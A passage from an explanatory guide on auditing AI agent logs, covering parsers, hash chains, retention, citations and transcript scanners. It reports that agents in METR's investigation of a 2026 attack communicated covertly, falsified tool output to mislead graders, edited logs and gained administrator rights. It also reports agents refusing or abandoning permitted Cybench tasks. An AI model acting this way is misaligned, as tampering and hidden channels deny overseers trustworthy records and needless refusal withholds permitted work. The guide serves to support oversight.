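In this experiment, a model read security logs and the parsers processed its output, so it did not test the parsing of agent logs. A renamed field in an agent log can cause similar silent loss, but this study is no basis for expecting a 76-point gap there. The study also covers only one small model and 50 examples.

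Garware and Zisad attribute the whole gap to the mismatch in field names, but that may overstate its effect. The mismatch explains the 0%, but the tolerant parser also cut off repeated text and merged detailed answers into broad categories. For example, it counted a specific variant of SQL injection, an attack on databases, as plain "SQL injection". Correcting only the field name might have produced a score below 76%. The unchanged severity score doesn't rule this out, because severity has only four levels and needs little merging.

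Garware and Zisad based their strict parser on the procedure from an earlier evaluation, which had reported 68% accuracy for threat type. One possible explanation for the gap between the two results is that the retrained model wrote its headings differently. If so, a parser that works for one version of a model can fail completely on the next.

Programs that evaluate parsers can have the same fault. Researchers who study ordinary software logs use "log parser" more narrowly, to mean a program that sorts lines into templates. For example, "Refund 4417 queued" and "Refund 4418 queued" share the template "Refund [number] queued". Many of these researchers measure accuracy with LogPAI, a public collection of test logs and scoring code.

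Yu and colleagues report two errors in that code. When it prepared the correct answers for some parsers, it deleted the variable parts of a line instead of replacing them with a placeholder, so "Refund 4417 queued" would become "Refund queued". It also recognised only one placeholder format, so it marked correct placeholders from the parser LogCluster as wrong because they include extra information. Fixing both errors changed accuracy by tens of percentage points. The report, in an appendix to a paper on log compression, doesn't separate the effects of the two errors, but Yu and colleagues suggest that many published results may need re-evaluation.

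Even correct scoring code needs a set of correct answers, and people disagree about what those are. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scored parsers against four versions of the answers that researchers had used for the same logs. Depending on the version, the accuracy of one parser, LUNAR, ranged from about 0.44 to 0.96 on logs from the OpenStack cloud software, and the best parser for a given log could also change.

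An operator who tests a parser against hand-labelled entries will face similar choices. One colleague might label L8 a success because of the HTTP 200, while another might label it pending because of "queued". The shop should agree in writing on how to label such cases before it calculates the parser's accuracy.

### Checking the parser

No single check finds every kind of mismatch.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
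|---|---|---|
| Count entries in and out | Entries the parser dropped | Entries it kept but classified wrongly |
| Reject unknown fields | New and renamed fields | An old name with a new meaning |
| Plant a known failure | A schema in which the parser can't see failures | Schemas without a planted failure |
| Read raw entries | Any mismatch a person can recognise | Rare formats |
| Report "not parsed" separately | Findings that rest on part of the log | Entries the parser read incorrectly |

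Comparing the number of entries before and after parsing would have exposed the problem with the 1,000 calls if the parser had returned only the 700 it could read. It would not have exposed the confusion over roles in the refund run, because the parser received eleven entries and returned eleven. The totals can also match when some entries are lost and others are duplicated. Comparing related counts is a better test. If a run has four tool calls and no tool results, there is almost certainly a parsing error or a gap in the log.

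A parser that stops at every unknown field may stop so often that someone eventually turns the check off. Greptime reports that every release of OpenTelemetry's conventions since version 1.37 has included changes for generative AI. It is more practical to set entries with unknown fields aside, process the rest, and report how many await review.

A parser should treat missing fields differently depending on whether the schema requires them. OpenTelemetry requires an operation name on its agent spans, so a span without one is faulty or uses another schema. Tool arguments are optional, so if they are missing, the operator may just never have turned on recording for them.

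To plant a known failure, the shop can run a test order whose payment lookup always fails and check that the parser reports it. The test should go through the real harness, because an entry written by hand will probably follow the schema the developer already had in mind, and the parser can then pass the test even if it misreads real entries. Each service and schema version needs its own test. In the example with 1,000 calls, the parser would have found a failure planted in the old schema, but the shop would still have reported 0% for its real calls.

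Reading a small random sample of raw entries usually catches common mismatches but can easily miss rare ones. If the parser can't read 30% of the entries, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If it can't read 1%, the chance is only about 10%, and the operator would need to sample 299 entries to raise it to 95%. Taking a few entries from every service and software version is usually quicker, because a rare format often comes from a single service.

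The final report should separate parser failures from findings about the agent. For any category with less than 50% accuracy, Garware and Zisad would require evaluators to say whether the model gave a wrong answer, gave no answer, or gave an answer that the parser couldn't extract. An operator can apply the same rule to logs. In the earlier example, the operator could correctly report "No failures found in 700 calls; 300 calls not parsed", but reporting only "no failures found" would mislead readers.

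A more tolerant parser can recover lost entries, but it can also introduce false matches. One that accepts any field with "amount" or "total" in its name might extract 128.40 from L3 as the amount paid, although L3 gives only the order total. That would appear to confirm the agent's unsupported claim in L6. Garware and Zisad acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tolerant parser accepted wrong answers, so their advice to treat published accuracy figures as lower bounds is safe only if false matches are rare.

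Even a small rate of false matches matters when real failures are uncommon. Suppose a tolerant parser finds all 30 failures among the 1,000 calls but also marks 2% of the 970 successful calls as failures. It reports about 49 failures, a rate of 4.9% instead of 3%. If the shop investigates every reported failure, it will waste time on about 19 calls that succeeded.

The shop can avoid most false matches between fields by keeping a list of which field in each schema version corresponds to which field in its reports. The parser uses the list for the versions it covers and marks everything else "not parsed". The shop can still run a tolerant parser alongside it and have someone read the entries where the two parsers' results differ. If they find a new format, the shop can add it to the list and reprocess the old logs, as long as it kept the raw entries and not just the extracted fields.

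## Missing, undated and altered records

Even a parser that reads every entry correctly can report only what the log contains. Some entries may be missing, undated or altered. Completeness is the share of events that the log contains. Integrity means the records were true when written and nobody has changed them since.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised all of these problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, mostly examining what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July. They had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for each dataset. They worked from the records of OpenAI, the agents' operator, whereas Hugging Face had reconstructed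 the attack from the target's side.

### Two sources that check each other

The first source was a copy of the message board through which the supposedly isolated agents had communicated. It contained about 1.2 million entries marked as messages, but most were fragments of files, which the agents had split into an average of about 179 entries each. After reassembling the fragments, the team identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and it believes that the entries it couldn't classify contain a few thousand more. METR's total is therefore over 70,000 messages and files. Counting every entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

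The second source was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning text. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading.

Each source could show gaps in the other. If a message was on the board but no transcript contained the action that wrote it, part of the transcript record was missing. The team used such cases to estimate how complete its transcripts were.

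### Estimating how much is missing

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. To find out how much of the attack this set covered, METR drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could match only three of those to a writer in its transcripts.

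OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six of the same 15 messages. Three of the 12 that had seemed to be missing were therefore in the transcripts all along, so a failed search can make a record look less complete than it is. Fifteen messages are also too few for a precise estimate, because finding six is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some that its search had missed, it estimated that the first set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

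The missing 70% affected the findings. METR's team warned in a draft that it might be overlooking important events, and it learned only from the larger set that agents had tampered with some of their own records.

A keyword search also finds only the runs that use the expected words. If the shop searched its logs for "failed", it would miss the refund run, because L5 contains "timeout" instead. The search results cannot show how common a behaviour is, because they exclude every run without the keywords. The share of runs with the behaviour will usually look too high.

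For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found with one simple search for the message board's name. Together with the first set, which partly overlapped, the team now had about 1,300 transcripts. It drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent but not to an action. In some of those six cases, the transcript ended before the agent wrote the message. In others, a reset of the agent's container (the closed environment it ran in) had erased that part of the transcript.

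These results answer two different questions.

| Question | Result | 95% interval | METR's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent that wrote the message in the set? | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.97% | "well over 95%" |
| Is the action that wrote it in the set? | 93 of 100 | 86.1% to 97.1% | "a bit over 90%" |

The intervals aren't in METR's report, but anyone can calculate them from the sample. The formula used earlier for the refund rates doesn't work this close to 100%, because it would give an upper limit above 100%. An exact method asks instead which true shares are compatible with the result. If *p* is the true share of messages whose author is in the set, the lower limit is the value at which a sample of 100 would include 99 or more such messages only 2.5% of the time:

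*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*) = 0.025

This gives *p* ≈ 0.946. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a sample would include 99 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*¹⁰⁰ = 0.025 and *p* ≈ 0.9997.

"Well over 95%" fits the best estimate of 99%, but the sample alone can't rule out a share slightly below 95%. How OpenAI built the set gives the claim some further support, since an agent that wrote to the board would normally have the board's name somewhere in its transcript. A separate METR calculation, which put the activity lost to container resets at 3% to 4%, also supports the second estimate.

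Both estimates cover only the main message board, so messages that agents sent elsewhere could not be in the sample. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the same internal software store. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. METR's team considers all of these other channels a small minority. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board could be missing from both sources.

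The shop can run the same test on its own logs by drawing 100 refunds at random from the payment provider's records and looking for the logged request behind each one. If it finds all 100, the log probably contains at least 97% of the requests that led to a refund. The test can't detect a missing request that never reached the provider, because the provider has no record of it.

### Estimating the time of undated actions

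The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators couldn't tell which agent had acted first or put the stages of the attack in order.

The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time from its surroundings, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web server's reply with the time in it. It then estimated the times in between by interpolation, which assumes that the entries between two known times are evenly spaced. If entries *a* and *b* have known times *t(a)* and *t(b)*, the estimate for an entry *k* between them is

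t(k) = t(a) + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t(b) − t(a))

If the order lookup in L3 is timestamped 14:00 and the reply in L8 is timestamped 14:05, the method assigns one minute to each of the five steps from L3 to L8 and puts L5 at 14:02. But if the payment lookup waited four minutes before it timed out, L5 arrived just after 14:04, and the estimate is two minutes too early. The method also puts L6 and L7 a minute apart, although the model wrote both in the same reply.

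To measure such errors, the team removed one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Across about 139,000 of these tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. Estimates were within about a minute of the known time in 90% of cases and within five minutes in 99.8%. The worst was off by about nine hours.

The method is probably less accurate for the undated actions than the test suggests. Known times tend to occur close together, since an agent that checks the time once may check it again soon after, so when the team removed one, there was usually another nearby. The actions that most needed an estimate were in long stretches without a known time, or near the start or end of a transcript, and the test contained few cases like these. METR acknowledges this and expects some estimates in such places to be wrong by hours.

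A second check was fairer but much smaller. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, ten of which lay between known times. The estimates for those ten were accurate to within a few minutes. But ten cases are too few to rule out larger errors in up to about 26% of such actions, because at that rate a sample of ten would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The estimates are good enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but weaker evidence for the order of two events a few minutes apart in different transcripts. The estimated time of one case of apparent tampering was before the message board existed. The team suspects that the time or the order of the entries was wrong, or that the case wasn't tampering.

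A harness can prevent most of this by writing the time, the time zone and a running number into every entry. The running number gives the order of entries from the same harness even if its clock is wrong. It also exposes some gaps, because a log that goes from entry 41 to entry 43 is missing entry 42.

### Records that someone could have changed

METR found that at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool output that agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the team came across several cases that its main search had missed. It also can't rule out more careful falsification that leaves no visible sign.

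The agents in these cases said they were trying to mislead the program that would score their test, a motive the agent in the refund run doesn't have. Still, the finding limits what a tool result can prove about an agent that could interfere with its surroundings. An investigator who suspects interference needs a record the agent couldn't reach, such as the payment provider's.

Many agents also edited log files they could open. Those edits didn't affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded them by a different mechanism. An operator can get the same protection by immediately sending each entry to a store the agent can't modify, as in Shah and Kathrotia's design.

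The message board was less well protected. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that hosted the board and could probably have changed or deleted messages. METR's team saw failed attempts to do so in the transcripts up to 13 July but had no transcripts from the following days. The team thinks a significant change is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one, but can't rule it out.

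The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had removed nothing from the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, which is some evidence that nothing was removed, but a careful deletion might not leave one. If OpenAI had given an outside party a fingerprint of the records on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed them since.

### Hash chains

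A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, which can serve as such a fingerprint. With a widely used function like SHA-256, the same text always produces the same code, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

A hash chain applies the function to a log one entry at a time:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

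*H* is the hash function, *h(i)* is the code stored with entry *i*, and *h(0)* is a fixed starting value. Each code is computed from its own entry and the previous code, so it indirectly depends on every earlier entry.

Suppose the shop chains L4, L5 and L6, and an employee later changes L5 from "timeout" to "paid, 128.40" to make the refund look justified. The codes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas a real SHA-256 code is usually written as 64 characters.

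| Entry | Code stored originally | Code recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| L4: get_payment | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| L5: "timeout", changed to "paid, 128.40" | a90b | 3f52 |
| L6: "Payment confirmed, 128.40." | 52d8 | e417 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at L5, where the problem starts. The code for L6 also changes, although its text is the same, because it depends on the code for L5. Deleting L5 or swapping it with L4 would also break the chain, but removing entries from the end would not, because L4 and L5 alone still form a valid chain.

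The employee can also defeat the check by replacing the stored codes with the new ones, which makes the altered log consistent. The change can then be detected only if a copy of the old final code, 52d8, exists outside the employee's control. Security engineers call this copy an anchor. The shop could send it to its auditor, to a timestamping service, or to a separate account that its own administrators can't alter. It should send the number of entries along with the code, so an auditor can tell if someone later removes entries from the end.

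An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the shop sent it. If the shop sends one every hour, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries without detection. Sending anchors more often shortens this period and adds little data, since a SHA-256 code takes up only 32 bytes.

Shah and Kathrotia's design relies on the operator not to rewrite the store. With an outside anchor, a customer or regulator doesn't have to trust that the operator left the anchored entries unchanged.

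A valid chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. L6 would pass the check even though no record supports "Payment confirmed". If OpenAI had chained its transcripts as it recorded them, the falsified tool output would have passed too. The chain also can't reveal an action that the harness never logged.

Harmless changes can also break a chain, such as when a log compressor drops a zero from a date or a program gives old entries new field names. The shop should therefore compute the codes from the original entries and keep those entries unchanged, even if its parser works from a converted copy.

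### How long model providers keep a copy

The company that supplies the model also receives much of what an agent reads and writes, but its copy usually doesn't last long. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Anthropic describes its default in two ways. According to its *API and data retention*, it doesn't retain prompts and outputs sent through its API by default, except for certain models. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a limit of 30 days from receipt. Under either default, an operator can't expect Anthropic to have the text two months later.

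| Provider | Data | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days for most services |
| OpenAI | Replies stored by the Responses interface | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI | Stored conversations and agent data | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic | Prompts and outputs of its most capable models | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
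| Anthropic | Transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, held for compliance | 6 years by default |
| Anthropic | Content flagged as a possible breach of its rules | Up to 2 years |

These periods have exceptions, such as when the law requires a provider to keep data longer. Providers set them for their own purposes, such as detecting misuse, not to meet the operator's need for evidence. Services Australia learned of the access to its portal after 84 days. A copy of the agent's run kept for 30 days would have been deleted 54 days earlier.

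Some operators have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or replies after processing a request. The operator may then hold the only copy of the text. If its harness doesn't log a tool result, nobody can recover it from the provider.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has generally required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt. Anthropic says that only a small group of approved reviewers can read the retained text, and that it records every access in a log the reviewers can't alter. A shop should protect its own agent logs similarly, since they contain customers' names, orders and emails.

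OpenAI is trying to detect the same kind of misuse without keeping the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for risks across several interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the prompts or replies behind it. The customer could keep the data on its own machines or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. In a later investigation, the signal might show that the system had flagged something, but investigators would need the customer's cooperation to see what it was.

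An operator can also destroy evidence by changing a setting. On its enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a shorter period. When an administrator saves a shorter period, everything older than the new limit immediately becomes due for permanent deletion. Before making this change, the operator should export any runs that are part of a complaint or an investigation.

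### Deleting an entry but keeping its hash

Most operators can't keep every log forever, because agent logs contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. It also lets people request deletion in many situations. Exceptions include data that another law requires the organisation to keep and data it needs for a legal claim. If the customer in the refund run disputes the refund, the shop may have grounds to keep the log of that run longer than the others.

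Suppose the shop has to delete L5 but keeps its code, a90b. An auditor can't recover what L5 contained from the code, but if someone else has a copy, the auditor can combine that copy with the code for L4 and check whether the result is a90b. A match would show that the copy is identical to the deleted entry.

Deleting L5 also weakens the evidence for the entries before it. The auditor can still use a90b and the text of L6 to confirm the anchored code 52d8. But without the text of L5, the auditor can't check that a90b followed from the code for L4. Someone could change L4 and its code, and the auditor couldn't detect it from the later anchor.

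The shop can avoid this by hashing each entry separately first and building the chain from those hashes:

d(i) = H(entry i)

h(i) = H(h(i−1), d(i))

If it deletes L5 but keeps *d* for that entry, the auditor can still check every link from L4 to L6.

A stored hash may still reveal personal data after the readable entry is deleted, if there are few enough possible texts to try them all. Suppose an entry contains only a known order number and an amount below 1,000.00. An ordinary computer can hash all of the about 100,000 possible entries in less than a second and find the one that matches.

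The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value that the harness adds to the entry before hashing it. An attacker would then need the salt as well as the right guess at the amount. If the shop keeps the salt, anyone who obtains it can still recover the text by guessing or use the hash to confirm a surviving copy. Deleting the salt together with the entry prevents both.

The remaining hash may still count as personal data under the GDPR, depending largely on whether someone could reasonably connect it to a person. A salted hash whose salt no longer exists is much safer than a plain hash of a short entry. The shop should settle the question with a lawyer before it designs the chain, because replacing old hashes later would break the link to the anchors.

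### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

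These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
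| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also has a grace period for some systems already in use, and the amendment clarifies which ones qualify. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the postponement did not change the Act's general application date, though some provisions have their own dates.

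A refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list concerns areas where a decision can seriously affect someone's life or rights. An agent that decides which of the shop's customers can buy on credit might be high-risk, because the list includes credit assessment. The shop would then have to keep that agent's logs for at least six months, so a provider's 30-day copy wouldn't be enough.

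Article 12 leaves much of the log design to the operator and its suppliers. For most systems it doesn't list the fields a log must contain, and it doesn't require hash chains or outside anchors. A shop could keep its logs for the full six months and still have no record of the amount it refunded, or no way to show that nobody had edited L5.

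## Citing single log lines as evidence

A line-level citation links a claim to the exact log entry offered as its evidence. If the shop tells an auditor that the payment lookup for order 4417 failed, the auditor will want to see the entry that shows this. A line number such as "L5" is enough when everybody has the same eleven lines in front of them. But in production, people convert, filter and reprint logs, so a bare line number soon points to the wrong entry.

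### What a citation should contain

A usable citation has four parts. The identifiers and the hash in this example are invented.

| Part | Citation of L5 | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | r-20931 | Many other runs may contain the same text |
| Entry identifier | Tool result for call c-2 | The reader has to search the whole run |
| Exact quotation | "timeout" | A mistyped identifier goes unnoticed |
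| Hash or version of the file | SHA-256 code beginning 4be1 | The reader may have a different copy |

The entry identifier should come from the harness and stay the same when someone converts the log. A call identifier alone is ambiguous, because the harness gives the same one to a tool call and its result. Messages without a call identifier can be cited by the running number that the harness writes into every entry.

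The run identifier should come from the harness too, because analysis software may assign its own. Docent, a program for analysing agent transcripts, generates an identifier for each run and doesn't let the user set it. The shop can store the harness's identifier in the run's metadata, so a citation still works for someone who has only the original log.

A hash of the whole file changes whenever the harness appends an entry, so for a log that is still growing, it is better to cite the hash of the single entry. The citation still needs the entry identifier, because two entries that both contain only "timeout" have the same hash.

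### How line numbers shift

Suppose a reviewer cites "line 6" of the refund log for the agent's statement "Payment confirmed, 128.40." The table shows what another reader would find there.

| Version of the log | Content of line 6 |
|---|---|
| Original | L6, "Payment confirmed, 128.40." |
| Lines wrapped at 70 characters | L5, the timeout |
| Tool results filtered out | L9, the email |
| Each entry printed over four lines | The second line of L2 |
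| Entries counted from 0 | L7, the refund request |

When lines wrap, L1 takes up two lines because it is 74 characters long, and every later entry moves down by one. The citation then points to the entry that contradicts the agent's statement. The numbering also changes in software that counts messages instead of lines. The model wrote L6 and L7 in one reply, which many formats store as a single message, so L11 becomes message 10.

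Products number items differently. Anthropic's citation format numbers documents and characters from 0 and pages from 1, and its ranges exclude the last item. Docent numbers messages from 0 and includes both ends of a range. "From 3 to 5" therefore covers two items in Anthropic's format and three in Docent's. If a citation also quotes distinctive text, readers can search for the passage even when the numbers are wrong or misread.

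### Four mechanical checks

An ordinary program can check a citation without a language model, in this order:

1. The entry exists. The program looks up the run and the entry identifier, and compares the hash with its own copy of the log.
2. The quotation matches. The program should ignore only differences that the storage format causes, such as a line break stored as the two characters "\n". It shouldn't ignore differences in numbers, dates or words like "not".
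3. The entry belongs to the right run and the right moment. A claim about what the agent knew when it requested the refund can rest only on entries the model had received before L7.
4. The citation names the author correctly. The user, the model or a tool may have produced the text. The program should check the type of the entry as well as its role, since some formats label tool results "user".

The last two checks work only if the reviewer uses separate fields to record the time and author that each claim assumes. Otherwise the program would have to extract them from a sentence.

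| Claim | Citation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent apologised to the customer | L12 | Fails check 1, because the run has eleven entries |
| The lookup found no payment | L5, "no payment found" | Fails check 2 |
| The agent knew the refund was queued when it requested it | L8, "queued" | Fails check 3 |
| The payment tool confirmed 128.40 | L6, "Payment confirmed, 128.40." | Fails check 4, because the model wrote L6 |
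| Order 4417 was paid | L6, correctly attributed to the agent | Passes all four |

The final row shows why someone still has to judge whether a cited entry supports the claim.

### Inspect Scout and Docent

Inspect Scout is an open-source library that searches transcripts with language models or text patterns. The UK AI Security Institute built it with Meridian Labs, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that Scout puts a label such as [M1] in front of each message, and the model cites these labels when it explains its answer. Scout then converts each label into a link to the original message. The link doesn't depend on the label's number, so it still works after filtering. Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* shows how to save the answer, explanation and links together, and a reviewer can click a link to open the message.

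These links point to whole messages, so a link to the message that contains L6 and L7 doesn't show whether the evidence is the agent's statement or its refund request. The shop should also ask for an exact quotation.

Scout's settings affect what the model can cite. By default, Scout leaves out system messages, which often contain the operator's standing instructions. An operator can also leave out reasoning text or tool calls and results. Without tool results, the model would receive "Payment confirmed" but not the timeout before it. It could then report that the agent had confirmed the payment, with a valid citation. Scout also combines messages from before and after compaction by default, so the model may cite an instruction that the agent no longer had in its context when it acted.

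A small detail in how code parses a reply can cause it to record a detection as a negative result. One example in *Custom Scanners* asks a model for yes or no followed by an explanation, then reads the first word of the reply. If the model puts "Yes" in bold, the reply starts with asterisks, so the code finds no word there and stores the result as "false". The explanation is still saved, but a reviewer who opens only positive results won't see it.

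Docent comes from Transluce, the organisation that tested o3. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes an analysis as a series of steps that a coding agent writes and a person can inspect. Some steps are database queries, such as one selecting every run with a refund. In others, a language model reads the selected transcripts and answers a question about each. The operator can require the model to cite specific passages for any text field in its answer. If the model receives only part of a transcript, the messages keep their original numbers.

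Docent identifies each step by a hash of its content. Transluce explains that a change in what the model receives produces a new hash, so Docent won't reuse answers from the old configuration. This lets an operator record which version of an analysis produced a finding. By default, Docent hides metadata from the model unless the operator includes it, so the model can't judge the order of events in two transcripts if their timestamps are stored in the metadata. A query returns at most 10,000 rows by default, so an operator with more runs has to fetch them in batches.

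### LEDGER's graphs

A citation connects one claim to one entry, but a conclusion often depends on several steps. *LEDGER* describes a system that arranges a whole session as a graph, so that a reviewer can start from a final claim and work back to the evidence. At the bottom are Trace Records, the preserved entries of the log. Above them are two layers of nodes:

| Node | Kinds |
|---|---|
| Evidence Node, action | Session control, user message, assistant message, tool call with its result |
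| Evidence Node, artifact | A file, patch, table, plot or other object that a reviewer can open |
| Workflow Node | Context, plan, inspect, execute, validate, claim |

Six types of edge connect the nodes:

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for a step | L1 makes the refund depend on payment |
| uses | A step takes an object as input | A script reads a data file |
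| produces | A step creates or changes something | The script creates a plot |
| informs | A result shapes a later step | The total in L3 shapes the amount in L7 |
| checked_by | A later step checks a result | A test checks changed code |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or choice | L10 gives weak support to "customer informed" |

LEDGER builds the graph in three stages:

1. It records events from Codex, such as the start of a session, each user message, and the moments before and after a tool call. It also copies Codex's transcript unchanged.
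2. A program sorts the transcript into Trace Records and links each one to its source. It keeps a note of missing or unfamiliar rows instead of silently dropping them.
3. A language model groups the records into Evidence Nodes and Workflow Nodes and decides which edges to draw.

Only the first two stages are deterministic. A "supports" edge is the model's interpretation, and the paper warns that this part of the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong.

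The method would turn the refund run into seven Evidence Nodes, one for each of the four tool calls with its result and one each for L1, L6 and L11. The two lookups would form an "inspect" phase, and the refund and email would form an "execute" phase. There would be no "validate" phase, because the agent never checked what had happened to the refund. That gap is easier to notice in a graph than in a long transcript. But if the model drew a "supports" edge from L6 to "Order was paid", the graph would make an unsupported claim look supported.

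The evaluation consists of two Codex sessions with GPT-5.5 and has no quantitative results. It doesn't measure how many edges were correct, whether a second attempt would produce the same graph, or whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster.

In the first session, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its script failed because an optional software package was missing, and the graph linked the failure to the repair and the successful second run. In the second session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. Its first version passed the tests, but the agent then checked how similar functions handled missing nodes, changed the code and tested it again. The agent's final message reported a single passing run, while the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour. These two cases show that the graphs can be useful, but they do not establish how often an operator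 can rely on one.

### The seven-step procedure

People can't read most of these logs. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, an introduction to Docent, notes that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a 300,000-token transcript would take about 15 hours to read. So operators use scanners, which are automated checks that search logs for a stated behaviour. Some scanners match fixed words or patterns, while others give the transcript to a language model with a question and a set of definitions.

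The guide by Dubois and colleagues sets out seven steps for building a scanner and using its results. Its running example is a test in which agents attempted 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark, ten times each.

| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Set out to find problems that could make the test results invalid |
| 2. Prepare a database | Removed empty and incomplete runs and standardised the metadata |
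| 3. Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs and searched for typical words |
| 4. Refine the question | Focused on whether the agents had refused tasks |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Defined four categories and tried them on a few transcripts |
| 6. Validate it | Compared its answers with a researcher's labels |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model |

The researchers examined the logs because the agents had scored unexpectedly low. They found that some agents had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then wrote a language-model scanner that sorted each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal by avoiding the task, and persistent refusal. They gave the scanner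 whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

In early trials on 10 and then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying it, so the team clarified the prompt. Validation then showed that the definition of indirect refusal didn't clearly cover agents that had given up and claimed that a task was unsolvable or the test environment broken. The team added this behaviour to the definition and compared the scanner with the validation set again. A set that has been used to improve a scanner is no longer an independent test of it, so an operator should keep some labelled runs aside for a final check.

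Dubois and colleagues recommend having scanners cite the relevant section or line numbers, because scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript. They also suggest asking for the explanation before the verdict and revalidating the scanner whenever the model changes. Their advice comes largely from practice, and they call for systematic experiments on questions such as how scanners handle long transcripts.

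An operator should be more careful with step 2 than the researchers. Incomplete runs can distort a benchmark score, but in production the agent may have sent a refund and then crashed before recording the reply.

### Precision and recall

Validation measures a scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall (or sensitivity), the share of real cases it finds.

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

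recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed cases)

Specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that the scanner leaves unflagged. As with the tolerant parser, false alarms can make up a large share of the flags when real cases are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 transcripts contain an unsupported refund, and the scanner has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Unsupported refund | No unsupported refund | Total |
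|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The scanner finds 18 of the 20 cases and raises 49 false alarms (5% of 980). Only 18 of its 67 alarms are correct, a precision of about 27%.

The same scanner would look much better on a validation set with 200 transcripts of each kind. It would find 180 real cases and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of about 95%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, would be 0.92 on that set and 0.41 on the 1,000 transcripts:

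F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

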